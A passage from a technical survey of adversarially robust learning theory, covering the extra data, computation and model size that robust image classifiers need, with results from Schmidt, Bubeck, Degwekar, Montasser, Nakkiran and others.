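Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which the extra data needed for robustness depends on the hypothesis class. In their Bernoulli model, θ is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. Every number in an input is also +1 or −1 and matches the corresponding entry of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ, independently of the others. One example is again enough for 1% standard error if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). For a picture with 784 pixels, the proof requires each pixel to match about 73% of the time.

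Linear classifiers, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, need far more examples to be robust. For budgets comparable to τ, they need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. Once the budget exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, even with unlimited data.

Adding a single nonlinear step removes the need for extra data, so one example is enough for robust learning too. Before applying the linear rule, the classifier replaces every positive number with +1 and every negative number with −1. An attacker who can change each number by less than 1 can lower a +1 to 0.1, for example, but cannot make it negative, so thresholding restores the original input exactly.

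Ordinary learning requires about the same amount of data in both models, but robust learning requires very different amounts. The data needed to train an accurate classifier is therefore a poor guide to the data needed to train a robust one.

### Subsampling MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The experiments in the same paper began with a case of overfitting. An adversarially trained network learned to classify nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but on test images its accuracy was 87% without an attack and only 47% with one. A similar experiment on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits, gave about 90% robust accuracy on test images, close to the accuracy on training images.

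Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with over 600,000 training images. They tested budgets of up to 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. For each subset size and test budget, they kept the best result over several training budgets and, on SVHN, two network sizes. The networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack.

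Part of this result is guaranteed, since an attack can only lower accuracy. The SVHN curves are more informative, because adding training images kept raising robust accuracy well after standard accuracy had levelled off.

The thresholding experiment shows that the amount of data needed depends partly on the network's design. The researchers replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with two fixed filters. One outputs zero for any pixel close to black and the other for any pixel close to white, so small changes to a fully black or fully white pixel don't change the matching filter's output. Networks with this layer needed significantly fewer images to become robust. The original network could have learned the same filters, but it needed more data. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

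These experiments measure how much data adversarial training needs with particular networks. They cannot show that a better method would need as much.

### How large the data cost can be

Bubeck and colleagues prove a limit in the other direction. Suppose that the true distribution is one of many candidates, that each candidate has a robust classifier, and that N classifiers are enough to cover them all. If these classifiers have a robust error of at most δ, then the number of examples needed to find one with a robust error of at most δ + δ′ is on the order of

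(δ + δ′)/δ′² · log N.

Suppose one of the N classifiers makes no robust errors. A classifier with a robust error of 5% gets a random example right under every permitted change with probability 0.95, and gets 500 of them right with a probability of about 7 in a trillion. A learner can therefore discard every classifier that fails on a training example and keep one that remains. With a million classifiers, about 360 examples leave a 1% chance that any classifier with a robust error of 5% or more remains. With a trillion classifiers, about 630 examples are enough.

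Because of the logarithm, the method needs only polynomially many examples even if the list of candidates is exponentially long. A list with 2^d entries has a logarithm proportional to d. The Gaussian model has roughly this many candidate patterns, so the method would learn it robustly from about d examples. This is more than the √d that averaging needs, but the method uses no special knowledge of the task. Bubeck and colleagues regard the result as evidence that adversarial examples do not come from a lack of data (World 3).

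Applying this to photographs requires an assumption about the candidates, since a continuous range of possible distributions has no finite list. The proof assumes that a neural network could generate each class of images approximately. More precisely, it must be possible to pair real images with generated ones so that the two images in each pair differ by no more than a small distance. Learners can then treat generators with nearly identical weights as one candidate, at the price of a slightly smaller budget. If the generator has m weights, each of size at most B, in ℓ layers with at most d units each, the logarithm of the number of candidates is at most on the order of

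mℓ · log(dB/δ′).

Unlike the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, this result does not require the generator to be smooth. It depends only logarithmically on the size of the generator's weights, so a small change in the random inputs may change the image a great deal.

A polynomial number of samples can still be very large. For a generator with 10 million weights and ten layers, mℓ is 100 million, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The constants are unknown, so this comparison is rough, but the theorem does not guarantee that existing datasets are big enough. It also assumes that robust classifiers exist, and its method of testing every candidate would take exponential time. For one such task, the same paper proves that a broad class of algorithms must do exponential work.

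### The cost on the worst distribution

Another approach is to fix a set of classifiers and work out how many examples are enough for any distribution. For ordinary learning, this number depends on the set's VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the set makes no errors, on the order of v/e examples are enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of e.

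In 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro showed that robust learning is possible for every set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension v, but the number of examples in their proof could grow exponentially with v. Two 2026 papers, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that on the order of v/e examples are enough for robust learning too, for any kind of permitted change. Hanneke and Shaeiri also prove that robust learning matches the ordinary rate when no classifier in the set is perfect.

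Both methods train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Adversarial training of a single classifier can fail on some tasks even with v = 1 and unlimited data, because the attacker can find a permitted change that fools that classifier. A change must fool at least half of the classifiers at once to beat the vote, and classifiers trained on different examples tend to fail on different changes.

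These theorems are consistent with the Gaussian lower bound. Linear classifiers on d numbers have a VC dimension of about d, so on the worst distribution both ordinary and robust learning need on the order of d examples. In the much easier Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d, which is still far fewer than d.

Separation between the classes can also remove the dependence on the dimension d. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers data that a linear classifier can separate with a margin. It shows that if the margin equals the budget, robust learning can need on the order of d/e examples on some distributions where accurate learning is easier. If the margin exceeds the budget by a fixed amount, the number of examples needed has an upper limit that does not depend on d.

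A large network that can fit any labelling of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the theorem's worst-case guarantee is too weak to be useful for that dataset. The vote also requires many training runs. Montasser proves that on some tasks the number of runs has to grow exponentially with v, however many examples are available. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10-sized inputs, his method needs on the order of 3,000 runs.

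### Paying with unlabelled images

Robustness requires a classifier to give the same answer throughout a small region around each image, and checking this does not require the image's label. In 2019, several groups therefore independently asked whether the extra examples need labels.

In the Gaussian model, the extra examples mostly do not need labels. Carmon and colleagues analyse self-training, in which a learner builds an ordinary classifier from the n₀ labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, and averages those examples as before. If a third of the guesses are wrong, they cancel half of the correct ones, and the average still contains the pattern at a third of its strength. More unlabelled examples then average away the noise. The number needed is on the order of n₀ε²√(d/n₀), the same rate as for labelled examples, although the constant in the proof is 72 times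 larger.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, prove a similar result for the original model, with one labelled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) finds that robust learning in this model can be almost as easy as ordinary learning once unlabelled data are available. All of these results reduce the number of examples that need labels, but not the total number of examples.

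In experiments on real images, adding images also improved robustness much more than labelling them did. Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and removed them from 32,000 others. Against a 20-step attack at 8/255, the best existing method reached 32.5% robust accuracy with the labelled images alone. Adding the unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, and restoring their labels raised it only to 55.5%. The unlabelled images gave about 94% of the gain from labelled ones. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues reached 75.3% robust accuracy at 4/255 with 73,000 labelled images. Adding another 531,000 images raised this to 86.0% without their labels and 86.4% with them.

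Uesato and colleagues found that their method beat training without the extra images by 6.3 points even when 48% of the guessed labels were wrong. They suggest that the extra images mainly teach the network to keep its answer stable, and teach it little about which answer is right.

Both groups also added new pictures to the full CIFAR-10 training set, taking them from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to select 500,000 that resembled the ten classes:

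| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 50,000 labelled images | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, with 500,000 unlabelled images added | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, with the same images added | 96.4% | 0% |

Robust and standard accuracy rose together, so at least part of the TRADES model's accuracy loss came from a shortage of data. The last row shows that extra images give no robustness unless the training method is designed to produce it. Returns diminished quickly, as 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of 500,000. Labels mattered less here too, since training on 8,000 labelled images with the 500,000 unlabelled ones gave higher robust accuracy than training on 50,000 labelled images alone.

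The measured gain from extra data depends on the strength of the attack. Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 web images and, with the same network design as TRADES, gained 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but only 0.8 under a stronger one. Robust accuracy was now low even on the training images, which showed that the network was too small to fit the larger training set. Increasing its depth from 34 to 106 layers raised the gain under the stronger attack to 3.7 points (from 52.6% to 56.3%).

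Unlabelled data also helps less when much of it is irrelevant. In the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues show that if only half of the unlabelled examples contain any signal, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total. When Uesato and colleagues increased their web images from 200,000 to 500,000, robust accuracy under the stronger attack fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, which they attribute to a larger share of unsuitable pictures. Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 images did help, perhaps because the classifier used to select them had learned to recognise pictures outside the ten classes. However, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) reports substantially higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adding cheaply collected pictures from a different source, and later researchers have used synthetic images for the same purpose.

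## Proofs that robust classifiers are computationally hard to learn

A learner may have enough examples to identify a robust classifier but no practical way to find it. Degwekar and colleagues call this case World 4. Bubeck and colleagues give a method that learns from few examples but takes exponential time, and they describe a task on which a broad class of algorithms cannot be much faster.

### Learning from averages

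Proving that a problem has no fast algorithm is very hard, so theorists usually either assume that some well-studied problem is hard or restrict the kind of algorithm they consider. Bubeck and colleagues restricted the algorithm, using Michael Kearns's statistical query model. In this model the learner chooses a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to τ. It never sees an individual example. A query about images might return the average brightness of the top-left pixel, or the share of cat pictures that a particular network labels "dog". Later queries can depend on earlier answers, and the number of queries is a proxy for computing time.

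Averaging over about 1/τ² examples is enough to answer such a query. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can be run using such queries because it relies on the average direction in which each parameter should move. So can logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard ways of fitting linear classifiers. Nearest-neighbour classification cannot, because it compares each new input with individual stored examples.

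Limiting a learner to averages can make an easy problem look hard. Suppose each input is a string of bits and the label records whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. A learner that sees individual examples can treat each one as a linear equation and solve for the positions, but one limited to averages needs exponentially many queries. In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues knew of no problems that were exponentially hard in this model but had a fast algorithm, except those involving linear equations of this sort. The model is still a common source of evidence for computational barriers, according to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026).

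### Two classes that differ only in secret directions

The moments of a distribution are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. Bubeck and colleagues start from two distributions of a single number. Both have the same first m moments as the standard normal distribution, but a value drawn from one is rarely close to a value drawn from the other. For example, suppose A is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and B is 0 with probability 2/3 and −√3 or +√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have an average of 0, an average square of 1 and an average cube of 0, like the standard normal distribution, yet every value of A is more than 0.7 away from every value of B. Distributions with more points can match more moments, but the gap between their values shrinks roughly as 1/√m.

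The full construction also blurs each point slightly. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) notes that later researchers proved hardness for the version with one secret direction using only the matching moments.

The inputs have d coordinates and are built around k perpendicular directions, which are chosen at random and kept secret. Along each secret direction, an input's value is drawn from A for one class and from B for the other. Along every remaining direction, both classes follow the normal distribution. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by measuring it along them and checking which set of values appears. The gaps in the k directions combine to put the classes about √(k/m) apart, so this classifier is robust.

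The classes look alike to anyone who doesn't know the secret directions. Every polynomial of degree m or less has the same average over both classes. A more complicated query can reveal a difference if it happens to test directions close to the secret ones. But there are exponentially many possible sets of directions, and these sets are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each answer rules out only a tiny share of them.

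So far the task is hard even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier that reads this coordinate makes no mistakes, and a learner can find it in polynomial time. An attacker whose budget exceeds ρ can erase the hint. Robust learning is then still possible from about d examples with unlimited computing power, but with statistical queries it takes at least

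2^(d^c) queries, for some constant c > 0,

to do noticeably better than chance, even if the answers are extremely precise.

The theorem does not specify c, and the bound for an image depends heavily on its value. For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the bound is about 5 queries if c is 0.1 and about 5 × 10¹⁶ if c is 0.5. The robust classifier's tolerance is also small relative to the inputs, since it grows no faster than about √log d, while a typical input has a length of about √d. Bubeck and colleagues think the most important open question is whether a similar result holds for natural distributions, and they point out that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

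### A task built from cryptography

In their second paper, Bubeck and colleagues replaced the restriction to averages with a standard cryptographic assumption, so the result covers every polynomial-time algorithm. They use a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a long one that no efficient algorithm can tell from random bits. Their generator has a trapdoor, a secret key that makes the two easy to tell apart.

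The generator, Blum–Blum–Shub, works with remainders after division by N, the product of two large secret primes. It starts from a square number, repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and records whether each root is odd or even. With the primes 7 and 11, N is 77. Starting from 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4 again, because 9² = 81 leaves a remainder of 4, 25² = 625 leaves 9, and so on. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even, the output is 1100. Anyone who knows the primes can take these roots easily, but for large N this is believed to be infeasible for anyone else. A string of the starting number followed by the output bits therefore looks random, but someone with the primes can recompute the bits and check them.

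In the classification task, one class consists of pseudorandom strings and the other of truly random ones. An extra bit in each input reveals the label, so ordinary learning is trivial. The attacker sets this bit to 0 on every input. The learner then has to tell the two kinds of string apart, and no efficient algorithm is much more accurate at this than random guessing.

A robust classifier exists because the generator's outputs are rare. If a generator stretches n/2 bits to n, at most one string in 2^(n/2) is an output, and a long random string almost always differs from every output in at least about 11% of its positions. A classifier that compares its input with a complete list of outputs can therefore tolerate changes to about 5% of the bits, but it takes exponential time.

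The trapdoor gives a fast classifier, but an attacker can break it by changing one bit of the starting number, because the number's roots then change and the recorded bits no longer match. Someone with the primes can still try undoing every possible set of changes, repeating the check each time. In a string of 1,000 bits, there are 1,000 ways to change one bit, about 8 trillion ways to change five and 3 × 10²³ ways to change ten. For any fixed number of changes, the count grows only as a power of the string's length, so the method counts as efficient, but the count grows exponentially with the number of changes.

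Bubeck and colleagues say their task has an efficient classifier that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves. Degwekar and colleagues point out that the known efficient classifier tolerates only a constant number of changed bits. Whether knowing the primes makes it possible to tolerate more is an open question in computational number theory.

### Tolerating many changed bits

Degwekar and colleagues repair the construction with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some of its bits change. The simplest code repeats each bit three times and decodes by majority vote, which corrects one changed bit in each group of three. Better codes encode a message as m bits, where m is only a constant factor larger than the message's length, and can recover the message after any m/8 of those bits change.

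Their task also replaces the generator with a pseudorandom function F, whose values look like coin tosses to anyone without a secret key. To produce an input:

1. Draw a random string x.
2. Append the bit F(x) for class 0, or the opposite bit for class 1.
3. Encode the result with the error-correcting code.
4. Put the label in front.

The attacker again overwrites the label. Someone with the key decodes the string, recomputes F(x) and compares it with the appended bit. This works even if the attacker changes any m/8 of the string's m bits, which is 500 bits in a string of 4,000. A learner without the key cannot predict F(x) for a new x, so its answers are no better than guesses.

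The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but almost all of modern cryptography depends on them.

Gourdeau and colleagues show that any hard learning problem can be turned into one where robust classifiers are hard to learn. They make 2k + 1 copies of every bit and append the correct label. An attacker who can change k bits can corrupt the label, but most copies of each original bit will still be correct. The proof works under both the original-label and the true-label definitions of adversarial error.

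In all of these tasks, the attack deletes the answer, and what remains would be hard to learn even without an attacker. Another task from Degwekar and colleagues is closer to the usual idea of an adversarial example. One class consists of the codewords of a random code, and the other of the same codewords with every bit flipped. The examples don't explicitly include the label, but a learner can work out the code by solving linear equations, and can then even generate new examples of both classes. The attacker flips a random set of bits, on the order of √m out of m, so the equations no longer hold exactly. Cryptographers believe that solving such noisy equations is infeasible. Whoever set up the code can keep a trapdoor that gives a fast classifier, which tolerates about √m changes.

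### From hard tasks back to cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a task has a robust classifier that is right on at least 90% of each class whatever the attacker does, but a single efficient attacker can limit every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60% accuracy. Then one-way functions exist.

In the proof, the attacked inputs from the two classes form two new distributions. These overlap very little, since the robust classifier separates them, yet no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. Cryptographers already knew how to build a one-way function from any such pair if samples are easy to generate. Roughly, it is easy to choose a class and produce an attacked input from it, but hard to recover the class from the input.

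The task would give a form of public-key encryption if the sender could generate fresh examples and the receiver could create the task together with its robust classifier. To send a secret bit, the sender would generate an example of class 0 or class 1 and run the attack on it, and the receiver would use the robust classifier to read the bit. The receiver's part may be impossible when the task comes from nature.

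Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if cryptography arose from natural tasks such as classifying images. They therefore offer the optimistic interpretation that if a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also an efficient way to learn one, which researchers have not yet found. That would place image recognition in World 5.

### Could photographs be such a task?

The optimistic argument also works with figures other than 90% and 60%. Under Degwekar and colleagues' more general condition, one-way functions would also exist if a robust classifier could reach 95% on two equally common classes and no efficient learner could exceed 90%. The argument therefore applies when efficient learners fall moderately short, as well as when they fail completely, as in the constructed tasks.

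The requirement of a single attacker is a more serious limitation, as Degwekar and colleagues warn. The same attacker must defeat every efficiently learned classifier, whereas real attacks on image models are tailored to the network under attack. They do not know whether cryptography still follows if the attacker may query the classifier first. They can construct one attacker that defeats every classifier that runs within a given time limit, but it may need more time than the classifiers do. Cryptography instead needs secrets that are quick to create but withstand opponents with much more time. Learning to classify images robustly could therefore be hard without yielding any cryptography.

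A learning problem counts as hard if every efficient algorithm fails on at least one version of it, but a one-way function requires randomly generated versions to be hard too. Gourdeau and colleagues note that theorists believe hard learning problems alone are not enough to build one-way functions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) shows that hardness of learning does not always need cryptographic assumptions. It derives limits on learning from NP-hardness, which concerns worst cases, by considering the number of examples as well as the computing time.

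Only a family of tasks can be hard to learn in this sense, because any single task with an efficient robust classifier could be "learned" at once by a program with that classifier built in. To apply the theorem to photographs, we have to treat the visual world as one draw from a family of possible visual worlds, and nobody has described that family.

It is also debatable how surprising cryptography from images would be. For years, websites asked visitors to read distorted text because computers could easily generate it but could not read it. Programs can now read it, which fits the optimistic interpretation.

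Robust classification is easier to learn on CIFAR-10 than on the constructed tasks, where efficient learners stay close to chance under attack however many examples they have. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, Bunzel's most robust network correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked images, and Carmon and colleagues raised robust accuracy by adding more images. A partial computational barrier is still possible, since some pictures may be robustly recognisable only through patterns that are very hard to find. Networks can fit their training images under attack, but this does not rule out such a barrier, because a large enough network could also memorise the training examples of a cryptographic task.

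### Polynomial time and practical limits

Images in a dataset have a fixed size, so the rate at which running time grows with input size does not determine whether an algorithm is practical. Checking every way to change ten bits in a string of 1,000 counts as efficient, but it would take about 8 million years at a billion checks per second. Conversely, an exponential lower bound may be only a handful of queries for inputs the size of an image.

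The cryptographic tasks are more informative at practical sizes, since cipher designers choose keys long enough to defeat real computers. Such a task would fit into a CIFAR-10-sized picture, with x and the bit that follows it drawn as black and white pixels. One grey pixel would reveal the label by being four steps brighter for class 1, so a classifier that reads it would be perfectly accurate on unaltered pictures. An attacker with the usual ℓ∞ budget of eight steps can erase this hint but cannot turn black into white, so someone with the key can still classify every picture correctly. Anyone else would have to break the pseudorandom function, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computational barrier is therefore possible at the image size and attack budget of the standard benchmark, although these pictures would look like static.

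### Conjunctions, linear classifiers and polynomials

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) point out in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* that the tasks in the cryptographic proofs are artificial. Other theorists have studied simpler and more familiar rules.

A monotone conjunction is a rule such as "bits 3, 17 and 40 are all 1". Gourdeau and colleagues study learning these rules from random n-bit strings under the true-label definition. A polynomial number of examples is enough if the attacker can change on the order of log n bits, but not if the number of bits the attacker can change grows faster than that.

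Suppose the rule is true only when 40 particular bits are all 1. A random string satisfies it about once in a trillion times, so a learner with a million examples will almost certainly see only the label "false". Always answering "false" is almost perfectly accurate on random strings. But about half of all strings have at least 20 of the 40 bits set to 1, and an attacker who may change 20 bits can make the rule true for any of them. The learner cannot recognise these altered strings, even with more computing power, because its examples do not reveal which 40 bits matter.

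For linear classifiers, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is easy to find because the attacker can choose the best direction for each coordinate separately. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) shows how to learn a robust linear classifier in polynomial time if a perfectly robust one exists. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) extends this to many other kinds of perturbation and gives an efficient method for data with random label errors.

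The next simplest classifiers output the sign of a quadratic polynomial. The effect of changing one coordinate now depends on the changes to the others, and finding the worst combination is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Awasthi and colleagues prove that learning a robust classifier of this type is also NP-hard, although learning one without the robustness requirement takes polynomial time. Robust learning is possible in polynomial time if the learned classifier only has to withstand changes that are smaller by a factor on the order of √log n, where n is the number of coordinates. For 3,072 coordinates, √log n is about 2.8.

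This hardness result covers only proper learning, in which the learner must output a classifier of the same type as the one it is looking for. It would not apply to a neural network trained on the same data. Montasser shows that the difficulty often lies in minimising the robust error on the training examples. For many standard classes, if an algorithm can do this efficiently, combining its outputs by majority vote gives efficient robust learning whenever a perfectly robust classifier exists. Adversarial training is a heuristic for this minimisation.

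When some labels may be wrong in arbitrary ways, the attacker's norm matters. Diakonikolas and colleagues study proper learners of linear classifiers that must come close to the lowest possible robust error, with inputs scaled to have a norm of at most 1. Apart from polynomial factors, their algorithm takes time

2^(O(1/ε²)) for the ℓ2 norm, and d^(O(1/ε²)) for the ℓ∞ norm.

With ε = 1/4, d = 3,072 and the unknown constants ignored, these come to about 65,000 and 6 × 10⁵⁵. Under a standard conjecture, no proper learner can greatly improve on the ℓ∞ figure.

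Recent results are more encouraging for data from certain distributions. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an algorithm for a family of distributions that includes the normal distribution. The algorithm learns a robust classifier nearly as accurate as the best linear one, in about the same time as the best non-robust method.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, extend this well beyond linear classifiers, for normally distributed inputs and ℓ2 attacks. They consider all classifiers for which the probability of an input lying within any distance r of the decision boundary is at most Kr, for some constant K. Their algorithm finds a classifier whose error is within e of the lowest in this class, and whose own boundary is within r of at most a constant times Kr of the inputs. When Kr is at most on the order of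 e, the running time is about

d^(K²/e²),

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches the statistical-query lower bound for learning the same class without any robustness requirement.

Finding the worst change to each input is NP-hard for the polynomials the algorithm uses, so it instead fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra variable, a. Q should be an upper bound on the classifier's score everywhere within distance |a| of x when a is positive, and a lower bound when a is negative. The algorithm enforces this by penalising any Q that changes faster with x than with a, and this penalty is easy to optimise.

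The result is consistent with the hardness proof of Bubeck and colleagues, which uses classes that differ only in how they depart from the normal distribution. It also does not give a practical method, because with K = 1 and e = 0.1 the running time is about d¹⁰⁰, with or without robustness.

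## Proofs that simple or small models cannot be robust

In the cryptographic tasks, a fast robust classifier exists but is too hard to find. A learner can also fail because its hypothesis class, the set of classifiers it searches, contains no robust one. If today's networks are too simple or too small to be robust, the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy comes from the hypothesis class, and a richer class would remove it. Nakkiran built two tasks for which this explanation is correct.

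### A vote over many weak clues

In the first task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input is a list of n independent numbers:

xᵢ = y with probability 0.51, and −y with probability 0.49.

The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 1/2, and the simple classifiers are the linear ones.

Suppose n is 40,000, and a classifier adds up all the numbers and outputs the sign of the total. For inputs with label +1, the total averages 800 with a standard deviation of 200, so the classifier errs about 3 times in 100,000. It also withstands random noise, since adding a random amount between −1/2 and 1/2 to each number only raises the standard deviation to about 208. But an attacker can lower every number by 1/2, which reduces the total by 20,000.

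A vote over fewer numbers is less accurate, and it gains robustness only when it uses hardly any of them. The attack takes k/2 off a vote over k numbers, so the vote survives only if more than three quarters of them match the label:

| Numbers in the vote | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 101 | 58% | less than 0.0001% |
| 40,000 | 99.997% | practically 0% |

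Nakkiran proves a general tradeoff for votes that give equal weight to every number they use:

robust accuracy ≤ (standard error)^γ,

where γ is about 0.16 for this budget. A vote with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 48% robust accuracy. The bound is loose, since the true figure is close to zero. For linear classifiers with arbitrary weights, the proof shows only that robust accuracy cannot exceed about 89%.

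The tradeoff disappears if the classifier starts with a nonlinear step that rounds each number to −1 or +1, as in the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues. Robust accuracy is then also 99.997%. The Tsipras theorem, by contrast, applies to every classifier. Rounding also helps little with colour photographs, as Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

### A fragile clue beside a hard function

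In Nakkiran's second task, no small addition to a simple classifier is enough. Let z be a random string of n bits and g a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each string. The input and label are

x = (ε·g(z), z), y = g(z).

Without an attack, a classifier that reads only the first number is always right. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier must compute g(z) from z.

This takes exponential time if g is a typical random function. There are at most 2^s programs of s bits but 2^(2^n) functions on n-bit strings, so nearly all of these functions need a program about as long as a full table of their values. For 30-bit strings the table has about a billion entries, and for 100-bit strings about 10³⁰. A classifier that stores the table is perfectly robust, since it can round z and look up the answer. The task belongs to World 2, because even someone who knew everything about it could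 not classify attacked inputs quickly.

The first number stands out, so Nakkiran also gives a version in which every number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The clue is the gap between a pair of numbers, which is 2ε for one label and 0 for the other. Other pairs encode the bits of z with gaps of 1/2 or 0. An attacker can close a gap of 2ε by moving each number by ε, but cannot close a gap of 1/2.

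Nakkiran thinks a function this hard is unlikely to appear in nature. A milder version of the argument needs only a function too hard for networks of current size. In that case, larger networks could be both accurate and robust.

### Learning by vote

A hypothesis class can contain a robust classifier, yet a learning algorithm that must choose from that class may fail to find one. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) give an example with a VC dimension of 1 in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*.

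Suppose 3m inputs are far apart and all have the correct label +1. Each classifier in the class answers +1 everywhere except at m points, its flaws, where it answers −1. Each of these flaws is close to a different input, and an attacker can move that input to the flaw. No two classifiers share a flaw. If only 2m of the inputs ever occur, the classifier whose flaws are all close to the other m inputs is perfectly robust.

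A learner with m examples cannot identify this classifier, because the examples include at most m of the inputs that occur and don't determine which others occur. On average, an attacker can fool the learner's chosen classifier on at least a quarter of inputs. More examples would solve this particular task, but Montasser and colleagues combine versions of the task with ever larger m into one class for which no fixed number of examples is always enough.

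A majority vote of any three of these classifiers is never wrong, because at most one of them has a flaw at any given point. The vote is not in the class, so a proper learner cannot output it. Montasser and colleagues' positive result for classes with a finite VC dimension therefore relies on improper learning, which may output classifiers from outside the class. Their method trains classifiers on small parts of the data until at least five ninths of them are right on any given permitted version of a training example. There may be infinitely many permitted versions, but they fall into finitely many groups according to which classifiers they fool, so the method needs to check only one from each group.

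Nakkiran's rounding classifier is also a vote of linear classifiers, each of which outputs the sign of one number. But the theorem guarantees only robust accuracy close to that of the best single classifier in the class. No linear classifier is robust on Nakkiran's task, so the theorem does not guarantee that a learner will find this vote.

### Exponentially large networks

A somewhat richer set of classifiers may be enough for robustness in these examples, but not on every task. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that some tasks require an impractically rich set, even though the two classes of data are well separated and a linear classifier labels them perfectly.

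The inputs form a grid over d − 1 of the d coordinates, and the labels follow no pattern across the grid. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below it for the other, so a linear classifier can read the label from it. An attacker can erase this difference by setting the coordinate to exactly 1/2. Points with different labels are still at least one grid step apart, so the nearest-class rule is robust, but a network must memorise the labels of the whole grid to be robust.

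A network with few parameters can produce only a limited number of labellings. From this, Li and colleagues show that if the grid step is 2ε, a network's robust error stays above a fixed constant unless it has on the order of

(1/2ε)^((d−1)/6)

parameters. With five grid positions per coordinate and the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture, this is about 10³⁵⁸. The bound holds for attack budgets of any size, because the clue in the last coordinate can be as faint as necessary.

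This result concerns the worst case over distributions, so it shows only that some well-separated classes require enormous networks. In the grid, neighbouring points have unrelated labels, so a network can classify them only by memorising them. Much smaller networks do little better than chance on it under attack, unlike the best networks on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also prove that if the linear clue is left out, even ordinary accuracy requires exponentially large networks in the worst case. Networks of practical size classify photographs accurately, so photographs are not a worst case for ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that the low robust accuracy seen in practice comes from the limited expressive power of networks and not from the training algorithms.

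The required size is smaller if the data lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with only k dimensions inside the space of all possible images. A network whose size is exponential in k, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, is then enough. In the worst case it needs on the order of

(√(k/d) / 2ε)^(k/2)

parameters, where 2ε is now the ℓ∞ distance between the classes. For CIFAR-10, with the estimate of 35 underlying dimensions, √(k/d) is about 27/255. If the classes were 16/255 apart, the least that allows robustness at 8/255, the bound would be about 11,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If they were more than 27/255 apart, it would give no information. The size that Li and colleagues prove to be sufficient is over 10¹⁰⁰, so the theorems leave the size needed for real images almost completely open. They also count only attacks that keep the image on the manifold, and a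 real attacker has no such restriction.

### Fitting the training images

Robustness on a finite training set takes far fewer weights. Li and colleagues show that a network with about Nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly classify N well-separated d-dimensional training examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, Nd is about 154 million.

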